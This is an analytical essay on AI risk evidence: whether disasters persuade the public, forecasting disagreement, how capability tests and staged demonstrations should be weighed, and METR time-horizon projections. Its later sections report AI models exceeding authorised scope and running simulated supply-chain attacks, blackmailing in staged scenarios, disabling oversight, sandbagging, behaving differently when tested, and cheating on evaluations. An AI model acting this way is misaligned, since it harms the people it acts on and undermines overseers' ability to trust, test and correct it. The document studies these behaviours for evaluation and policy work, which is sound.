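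In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) objects to the hope that a visible disaster will persuade people. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause on the most advanced AI. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest or settled on another explanation.

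Her real examples concern experts. She recalls that AI safety researchers used to agree that they would want to shut everything down if they ever saw a model pretend to share its developers' aims. When an Anthropic experiment produced this kind of behaviour, they argued about whether it was what they had meant, and the researchers who ran the experiment criticised journalists for misleading reports. She thinks something similar happened with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Models passed versions of it, and experts debated whether the tests were rigorous enough. In both cases the public got used to the behaviour while the experts were still arguing.

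Elmore is right that people seldom agree on what an event means while it is happening, which fits Birkland's later view. But her examples are weak evidence about disasters, because neither harmed anybody or disrupted daily life. In a comment on her post, Stefan Torges similarly doubts that either was a shock in the political scientists' sense. He suggests the release of ChatGPT as a better case, since it set off a flurry of policymaking, although little of it lasted. Researchers also had good reason to argue about the Anthropic experiment, because journalists mislead people when they treat a staged demonstration as a measure of ordinary behaviour.

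ChatGPT was also the event that persuaded Elmore. She had studied whether computers could learn to use language as people do, and when she saw one hold a conversation, she changed her mind about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and quit her job. This happened without any deaths. She thinks ChatGPT persuaded her because she already knew what such a machine would mean. On her account, an event mainly persuades people whom earlier arguments have prepared, so she wants campaigners to give the public a similar understanding in advance.

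The writer Gwern, whom another commenter quotes, thinks it is circular to say you will worry about AI only after a warning shot, because that amounts to promising to be convinced by whatever convinces you. Gwern also expects that early failures will tend to look clumsy or funny, as Bing Chat's empty threats did. The developer will patch the fault, and people will take the lack of harm as a sign that there was no danger.

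One way around this is to ask people beforehand what would change their minds. A model caught secretly copying itself out of its developer's computers might convince many officials, because it would have shown both the ability to escape and an apparent tendency to try. A model that sometimes writes insecure code would convince few. Researchers could describe a demonstration to officials before running it and ask them to agree that a positive result would call for action. Such an agreement resembles a trigger, but it commits officials to an opinion rather than a company to an action, so it is easier to back out of. Asking beforehand also shows when someone's standard is impractical. One researcher said he would be convinced if an AI took control of a data centre, but by then it might be too late to act.

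### Support for prevention without a disaster

Survey research by Bechtel and Mannino found that Americans with medium or high exposure to disasters, such as people in hurricane zones, were no more willing to support preparedness spending than people with little exposure. This counts against the view that only events persuade, which implies that people who have lived through a disaster should be keener on prevention. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that the findings suggest people resist the spending because they lack information or have misconceptions about the advantages of preparedness over relief. If so, campaigners could win some people over by explaining those advantages.

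Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, go further and argue that most voters already want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, using quotas and weights instead of random samples. They told respondents how relief differs from prevention and that more spending might require a tax increase. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to give priority to prevention and 20% to relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

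People may say they support prevention because it sounds responsible. To check this, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending before saying anything about prevention. About 30% mentioned prevention, and 33% mentioned relief. Those who mentioned prevention were also more likely to support it later in the survey.

The researchers then tested whether opposing arguments would weaken the preference. Half of the respondents read nine reasons for favouring prevention and then said how far they agreed with giving it priority. The other half read ten reasons for favouring relief before reading the same nine reasons and answering the same question. Average support, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 in the first group and 0.72 in the second, so the opposing arguments had a small effect. The study had no group that answered without reading any arguments, and the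 researchers did not check whether the effect lasted beyond the survey.

In another part of the survey, respondents judged imaginary governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused. Raising prevention spending won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as raising relief spending. The share of respondents who said they would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

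So people still supported action when told what kind of cost it would involve, but they weren't given an amount. A voter may accept "increased taxes" and still object to another $400 a year. Bechtel and Mannino did use amounts, and more than 60% of their respondents supported spending between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would prevent $20 million of damage in a flood. That was public money, though, and Gilens and colleagues acknowledge that opposition to climate policies can be strong when people notice what they would personally pay. They also note that support can vary greatly between specific measures against the same threat. Support for "AI safety" in a poll is therefore weak evidence of support for a six-month pause that would keep a better medical assistant off the market.

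Real votes are better evidence than hypothetical ones, but few exist. Gilens and colleagues found 11 legislative referendums between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislative referendums in general. With only 11 cases, a single different result would have erased the gap. Some of these votes also came soon after a disaster, so the record does not show that voters would have approved the measures without one.

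The 2021 survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which might have made people unusually keen on prevention. By 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the drop in support for relief, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention. So the pandemic may have raised support for prevention, but most of that support did not depend on the pandemic being in the news.

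These results and Healy and Malhotra's finding that preparedness won no votes can both be true, because Gilens and colleagues told their respondents exactly what each governor had done. Outside a study, voters seldom learn that a county has improved its drains, while television covers relief after a flood. According to research that the paper cites, state legislators also wrongly believe that their constituents care more about relief than prevention, so they have little reason to advertise prevention.

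A disaster may therefore matter less for changing people's opinions than for making them pay attention to an opinion they already hold. Elmore thinks the same is true of AI. In her view, most people would already accept a pause but do not treat it as their top issue. If she is right, the main obstacle to rules on AI is a lack of public attention, and campaigners could make legislators' votes on AI visible instead of waiting for an incident. But disaster prevention is an easier case, because floods are familiar and no large industry disputes that they happen. A voter who has never heard of a capability test has no settled opinion about it, so an incident could not simply draw attention to an existing view.

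### When experts argue at length

Months of debate hardly narrowed disagreement about threats to humanity in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The 169 participants had time to read the evidence, so they should have been easier to persuade without a disaster than most people. About half were specialists, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. They disagreed most about AI. The median specialist in AI put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

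The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. They agreed more about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity and the concerned group gave 40%.

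The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics expected such a finding to raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. They expected a smaller rise, to 0.25%, after a visible disaster in which a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

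The sceptics may be poor judges of how they would feel after 100,000 deaths. The small increase in their forecast could also be sensible, because a disaster on this scale might cause governments to act and so make a later catastrophe less likely. In that case, the sceptics could support strict rules after the disaster while hardly changing their forecast. With so few participants, the exact figures matter less than the finding that different people responded to different evidence.

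The disagreement between the groups also matters less for justification than it looks. Under the cost–loss rule, even a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe would justify a very expensive measure that was likely to prevent it. The sceptics could therefore accept such a measure without sharing the other group's fears, if they believed it would work.

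## How well tests and staged demonstrations show a dangerous capability

The sceptics in that exercise expected to worry more if independent evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. How worrying such a finding should be depends on how the evaluators reached it and what else has to happen before people get hurt.

### The chain from test to harm

A dangerous ability leads to harm only if four things are true. The system can do the task in a test. It can also do the task under real conditions, with real equipment and obstacles. Someone makes the attempt, or the system does so unasked. And the existing defences fail, from the developer's safeguards to the victim's own security. The probability of harm is therefore

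P(harm) = P(ability in the test) × P(ability in real conditions) × P(attempt) × P(defences fail)

where each factor assumes that the ones before it hold. Suppose an official puts the factors at 90%, 50%, 30% and 20%, so that the chance of harm is 2.7%. If a flawless test then proves that the model can do the task, the chance rises only to 3%, because she already expected the result. If she had thought the ability only 10% likely, the same test would have raised the chance of harm from 0.3% to 3%. A surprising result should often change her other estimates too, since a model that does much better than expected in a test will probably do better outside it.

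The table gives a rough idea of which parts of the chain each kind of test covers.

| Kind of test | Ability in the test | Ability in real conditions | Attempt | Failure of defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biology or hacking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Attack on a simulated network | Yes | Partly | No | Automated defences at most |
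| Count of harmful acts that nobody requested | Yes | Partly | Partly, for a model acting unasked | No |
| Staged demonstration | Yes | No | Only that it is possible | No |
| Trying to get around a model's safeguards | No | No | No | The developer's safeguards only |

Whether a criminal or a hostile state would attempt an attack is mostly a question for police and intelligence agencies. Testing the model can help answer it only indirectly, for example by showing how cheap an attack would be.

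### Novices in a laboratory

The best AI models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, attended 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

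Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease. Without instructions, participants had to work out a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main outcome was whether people finished all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

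So few people finished that this comparison reveals little. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Their result is easy to misquote as showing that AI made no difference, when the trial only failed to find a significant one.

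Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned comparison would.

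The trial shows that models that do well in tests can be much less useful to beginners. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

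A real attacker might be better at using AI than these participants, or might already have some training. But he would also face obstacles that the trial left out, such as getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps into one project. The result weakens the common inference that a model which beats virologists in a written exam must make novices dangerous. It doesn't show that the models of late 2026 are safe, because the trial tested older models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

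### Attacks on simulated networks

In AISI's network tests, the model does the work itself, so an unskilled user cannot limit its performance. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview took over the simulated company network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

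Ten attempts are too few to establish the apparent doubling. If the two versions were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. A second simulated network, which includes industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version never completed it, and the later version did so in three of ten attempts.

The April failure shows how weak a negative result can be. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test barely measured its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI also limits how much text a model may process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. A richer attacker could let the model run for longer.

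The harder network that AISI used in December was designed to be more realistic than these two undefended ones. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure problem cut one other run short. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 74% or more, which leaves little doubt about GPT-6.2 Astra's ability in the test.

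It is much less certain what the models could do outside this test. AISI set up the network incorrectly, which gave the models more access at the start than it intended. Every run contained the same mistake, so more successful runs would not have revealed it. Help Net Security lists other differences from real conditions: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature, and no security staff, human or AI, were watching for intruders.

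Other differences could make the test understate the danger. Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help, but he did not accept the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He based his view of British networks on the security practices his agency commonly sees, and AISI did not measure this, so an official who relies on his view needs to trust both the test and Haigh's knowledge of British companies.

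The test also gives evidence about whether anyone would try. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the price would not deter many criminals who had a version of the model without safeguards.

### Harm that nobody requested

A model that can attack a network when told to may never do so unasked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a test, which AISI published in September 2026, of what pre-release GPT-6 Astra would do unasked. AISI gave the model a security task with a limited scope inside a simulation and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 29.2% of runs, the model went outside that scope and completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

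To test whether Astra had misunderstood the task, AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the simulation were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks, so unclear instructions may explain some of the 29.2% but not all of it.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. At a company where someone read the request and refused, the attack might not have happened. The test is therefore a better guide to how Astra would behave without close supervision than with it.

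OpenAI got the opposite ranking from its own test, which it built after the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds what it is authorised to do. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI has a commercial reason to publish flattering results, but both tests may be accurate, because a model can learn to respect limits in one kind of situation and still ignore them in another.

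Each percentage therefore describes how often Astra did something in one set of scenarios, and a different set would have given a different rate. Comparing models is more informative than looking at the rate alone, but here even the comparison depends on who designed the test. AISI also acknowledged that its test, which it based on past incidents, can miss new kinds of failure.

### The blackmail scenarios

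Anthropic's blackmail scenarios of 2025 are probably the best-known staged demonstration of harmful behaviour by AI. Anthropic's researchers invented a company and put a model in charge of its email. The emails it read showed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers had also given the model a goal that the replacement would threaten, but they had not instructed it to blackmail anyone.

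In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and several models from other companies did so nearly as often. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, the models they tested hardly ever blackmailed anyone. This suggests that the motive made a difference and that the models were not merely reacting to a secret in the inbox.

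The result shows that a model trained to be harmless can choose blackmail without being told to, if it has private information, a motive and few other options. It does not establish how often this would happen at a real company. The researchers deliberately left the model few ways to avoid replacement, and they could probably have raised or lowered the rate by rewriting the emails. Estimating a rate for ordinary use would require knowing how often models face situations like this one.

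In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. They mention the blackmail scenario only briefly, but many of their criticisms apply to staged demonstrations in general. They all worked at AISI, and they say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

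"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers and journalists were thrilled. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

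Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the work on AI, where researchers report striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and describe models in terms of beliefs and desires before ruling out more ordinary explanations. In one study, researchers told a model that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. When they then gave it an opportunity to disable an oversight mechanism, it sometimes did. The model may have been scheming, or it may just have been following an unusually forceful instruction. The study shows that the model had the capability to disable the mechanism, but it is much weaker evidence of a *propensity*, a tendency to take such steps without that kind of pressure.

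The usual reply is that such a demonstration is an existence proof, so it does not have to measure how often the behaviour occurs. If a company claims that its training rules out blackmail, one clear case refutes that claim. An aircraft mechanic who finds a crack in one wing inspects the others without waiting for an estimate of the crack rate. Rare behaviour can also matter when a system is widely used. If people ran a model ten million times a day and it did something harmful once in a million runs, it would act harmfully ten times a day.

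The reply is correct that an existence proof does not require a frequency, but controls are still needed to establish what was demonstrated. Washoe may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird, and one observation could not distinguish these explanations. Similarly, a model might blackmail an executive because it is pursuing a goal of its own, or because it has learned from fiction what a character with a secret and a deadline does next. The harm to the executive would be the same either way, but the explanation affects where we should expect the behaviour to recur.

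I think the blackmail demonstration justifies looking for such behaviour, monitoring models that handle private information, and asking developers to report what they find, but a pause would need much more evidence. AISI's September test is stronger evidence of a propensity because AISI counted the attacks, compared three models, and changed the instructions to check one of the more ordinary explanations.

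### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an ape, which could not know that a journal would publish its results, an AI model may have been trained on thousands of papers about testing AI models. Summerfield and colleagues report that when researchers asked models whether a conversation came from a test or from ordinary use, the models could tell the two apart with high sensitivity. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment with an AI agent isolated on the institute's research computers. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

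If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in use. It might deliberately do badly in a capability test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research, but told it they would not release it if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it had without this information. This was a staged demonstration too, because the researchers had given the model its reason to fail.

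Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that recognises a contrived scenario might play along and do something it would not do to a real person. Anthropic's blackmail study, though, suggests that models behave better in tests. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in under 7% of the runs in which it wrote that it was in a test, compared with about 55% of those in which it wrote that the situation was real. This comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers did not control what the model believed, so the runs may have differed in other ways. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable record of what produced its answer. In research that Summerfield and colleagues cite, models often changed an answer because of a hint but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of those cases.

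AISI named the same problem as the main limitation of its September test of Astra. Astra may have detected signs that it was in a simulation and acted differently as a result. AISI still concluded, from the transcripts and earlier incidents, that the model might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

Models can also get good scores by cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, by breaking the rules to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating would make a model look more capable at the task than it is, though its willingness to break the rules is a separate worry. AISI has people read the transcripts to keep cheating from inflating its published results. It knows of no successful cheating in those results, but reviewers could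 miss a clever enough case.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, a clear pass loses little of its value as evidence, because the model can't fake an ability it lacks if the testers prevent cheating. A reassuring result loses much more, because the model may have failed on purpose or behaved well only while it thought it was being watched.

### How often a test is wrong

Even an honest, well-run test is sometimes wrong. The chance that a positive result is correct depends on how often the test is wrong and on what share of the tested models are dangerous.

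If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 80 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones. A model that tests positive then has a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 of 170), even though the test is right about most models. Of the 830 models that test negative, 20 are dangerous, or 2.4%.

The same calculation is easier to extend when it uses odds:

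odds after a positive result = odds before × (share of dangerous models flagged ÷ share of harmless models flagged)

The odds start at 1 to 9, and a positive result multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, which is 8. That gives odds of 8 to 9, or a probability of 47%. A second positive result from an independent test with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 9, or 88%. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9.

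Suppose the official has used the cost–loss rule to decide to hold back a model if it is more than 50% likely to be dangerous. The table shows what she should do after various results.

| Independent results | Chance that the model is dangerous | Hold back at a 50% threshold? | Hold back at a 1% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 47% | No | Yes |
| Two positives | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| One positive, one negative | 16% | No | Yes |
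| One negative | 2.4% | No | Yes |
| Two negatives | 0.5% | No | No |

At a 50% threshold, one alarming result is not quite enough to justify the measure, and she should order another test first. If the possible loss is so large that her threshold is 1%, even one reassuring result is not enough to justify releasing the model. People who agree about the test may therefore disagree about a release because their thresholds differ.

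These figures depend heavily on the assumption that 10% of models are dangerous. One positive result means a 7.5% chance that a model is dangerous if only 1% of models are, and a 77% chance if 30% are. Nobody has a record of which past models were dangerous, so both the starting figure and the error rates are judgements. Developers of medical tests can check them against patients whose condition later became clear. AI testers mostly cannot do this yet, because few models have been in use for long after a serious warning and newer models soon replace them.

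The jump from 47% to 88% also requires the second test to be independent, meaning that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two tests that share a method often make the same mistakes. Suppose the second test uses the same simulated network as the first, with the same setup error. A harmless model that got into the network because of the error will probably get in again. If the second test flags 76 of the 80 dangerous models that the first one flagged, but also 72 of the 90 harmless ones, a model flagged by both tests has a 51% chance of being dangerous, only slightly higher than the 47% after one test.

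Reassuring results can mislead in the same way. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well each time, ten clean results are little better evidence of safety than one. Testing by a second laboratory is useful only if its method would fail for different reasons, so reusing the first laboratory's scenarios does not solve the problem.

### What makes a result hard to dismiss

Recording predictions before a test makes it harder to dismiss the result as obvious or meaningless. Before the laboratory trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, and that 12% would without it. Both figures were much too high, as was the gap between them. AISI instead underestimated AI when it expected that the models of 2026 would not beat its hardest network. These errors are a reason to distrust confident guesses on either side about how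 ability in a test translates into anything else.

Stating the main outcome in advance also limits what researchers can emphasise. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues could have presented this as an alarming main finding, but they had registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. They lowered the standard for success in one task after the trial ended, but did so before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not have used the change to favour either group.

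More than half of the beginners in the trial's control group grew cells without AI, so AI can't be credited with all the successes at that task.

Human baselines serve a similar purpose when the model works alone. AISI only estimated how long its 32-step attack would take experts. In its collection of shorter cyber tasks, it timed human experts on just over a third and relied on estimates for the rest. It would also help to know how often hired hackers could break into the December network. The model adds a new danger if most teams would fail, but if a competent team would succeed every time, it makes an attack that companies already face cheaper and faster.

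Outside replication is strongest when the second group uses a different method. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and it found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category. An error in AISI's simulated network could not have produced these results, so they support the conclusion that Astra is the more capable attacker. The evidence conflicts on whether Astra is more likely than its predecessor to attack unasked, since AISI and OpenAI ranked the two models in opposite orders. An official should therefore rely more on the evidence of what Astra can do than on the evidence of what it tends to do.

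The easiest way to dismiss a result is to say that the conditions were unrealistic, but realistic conditions can be dangerous. In July 2026 AISI ran cyber tests in which agents could reach the live internet. AISI disclosed that the agents went beyond what the test allowed in 10 of 122 runs, and that some of their actions were directed at real people and organisations. Critics could not dismiss those actions as attacks on a simulation. AISI has since changed its security arrangements, and it ran the December test with the internet off.

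## How far a trend can be projected

Tests like these measure models that already exist. An official asking a legislature for new powers, or deciding when to start building a safeguard, has to rely on a projection.

To project a dangerous capability, a forecaster chooses a measure and assumes that it tracks the ability that matters. She then fits a curve to past results, assuming that the results are comparable and that the curve has the right shape. To extend the curve, she has to assume that whatever drove past growth will continue. Finally, she argues that a model at some future point on the curve would be dangerous, which she can't establish from the curve alone.

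The best-known projection in AI uses METR's time-horizon chart. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher scores on it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a logistic curve is then fitted to the model's results, to predict its chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can be written as

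odds of success = (h/t)^k

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even.

In the spring of 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, meaning the model would complete about half of tasks that long. Its 80% horizon was about four hours, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On these figures, the odds of success roughly halve each time the task doubles in length. If this pattern held far outside the range METR measured, the model would succeed at least 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less, but would complete about 9% of month-long tasks.

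The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because the main problem with these systems is reliability. An attacker who can try again may not need reliability, but repeated attempts help less than the 50% figure suggests. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours and failed every time on another third, so trying again would have made no difference on most of them.

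The horizon also does not measure how much of a person's job a model can do. The human testers were new to each task, and somebody who knew the project would often have been much faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticises METR for relying on a small and biased sample of testers. He also points out that few of the tasks penalise mistakes and none involves working with or against anyone else.

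The rate at which models are really improving may also change a lot while the doubling time of their time horizons stays steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

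### From 16 hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from 16 hours, the horizon has to double about 3.4 times:

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

The time this takes depends on which doubling time the forecaster uses. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024, and several later estimates were about four months. The starting point is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table shows the number of months for each combination of doubling time and starting point.

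| Horizon in spring 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 13.5 | 24 |
| 55 hours | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Across the nine cases, the month-long horizon arrives in anywhere from five months to two and a half years. This range is too wide for a law that takes effect on a fixed date, but it can still guide preparation. If a safeguard takes a year to build, an official should probably start now, because the horizon arrives within a year in four of the cases. She has much less reason to impose a ban now, since in the slower cases she could wait a year to see which projection was right.

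In November, METR published new measurements that included much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and kept doubling at that rate, it would reach a month in about April 2027. The middle cell of the table gives nearly the same date. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because METR had changed the tasks and its figure for Mythos Preview was only a lower limit. The fastest projection in the table already looks wrong, because it put the one-month horizon at about September 2026.

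All nine projections assume a constant doubling time, but there are reasons to expect it to shorten or lengthen. The early 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributed the recent speed partly to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of all computing power and could no longer grow so fast. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

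Progress might instead speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's scores on a broad index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even if that evidence were published, it might not settle the question, because METR thought much of it had several plausible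 interpretations.

Small changes in assumptions about acceleration have large effects on a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model with a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of an AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. There is little data to show which value is right.

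### When a model outgrows the test

A horizon is easiest to measure when the model completes some tasks and fails others that are a little longer. By 2026 the best models were completing many of the longest tasks METR had. In January METR raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but it still warned in May that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

Suppose the 20 longest tasks in a test each take 16 hours, and k is 1. A model that completes nine of them has a horizon of 13 hours. If it completes 16, the horizon is 64 hours, and if it completes 18, the horizon is 144 hours. Those last two successes more than double the horizon, to nine times the length of the longest tasks. A real calculation uses all the tasks, so it is somewhat more stable, but it has the same problem.

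Analysts' choices also matter more near the limit. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). At an 89-day doubling time, a 20% error moves a projected date by only about a month. Changing the tasks can move it further. The January update cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which brings the projected date of a month-long horizon forward by more than two months, although no model had improved.

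The extreme case is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon METR could score in June 2026 at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust. The most likely reason for the spread is cheating, which AISI also saw in more than a tenth of the model's runs in its tests. If a model breaks the rules to complete a task, the evaluator can count the run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be untrue. Counting it as a success makes little sense as a measure of how well the model writes software, but more sense if the evaluator is worried about a model that achieves its goals by breaking rules.

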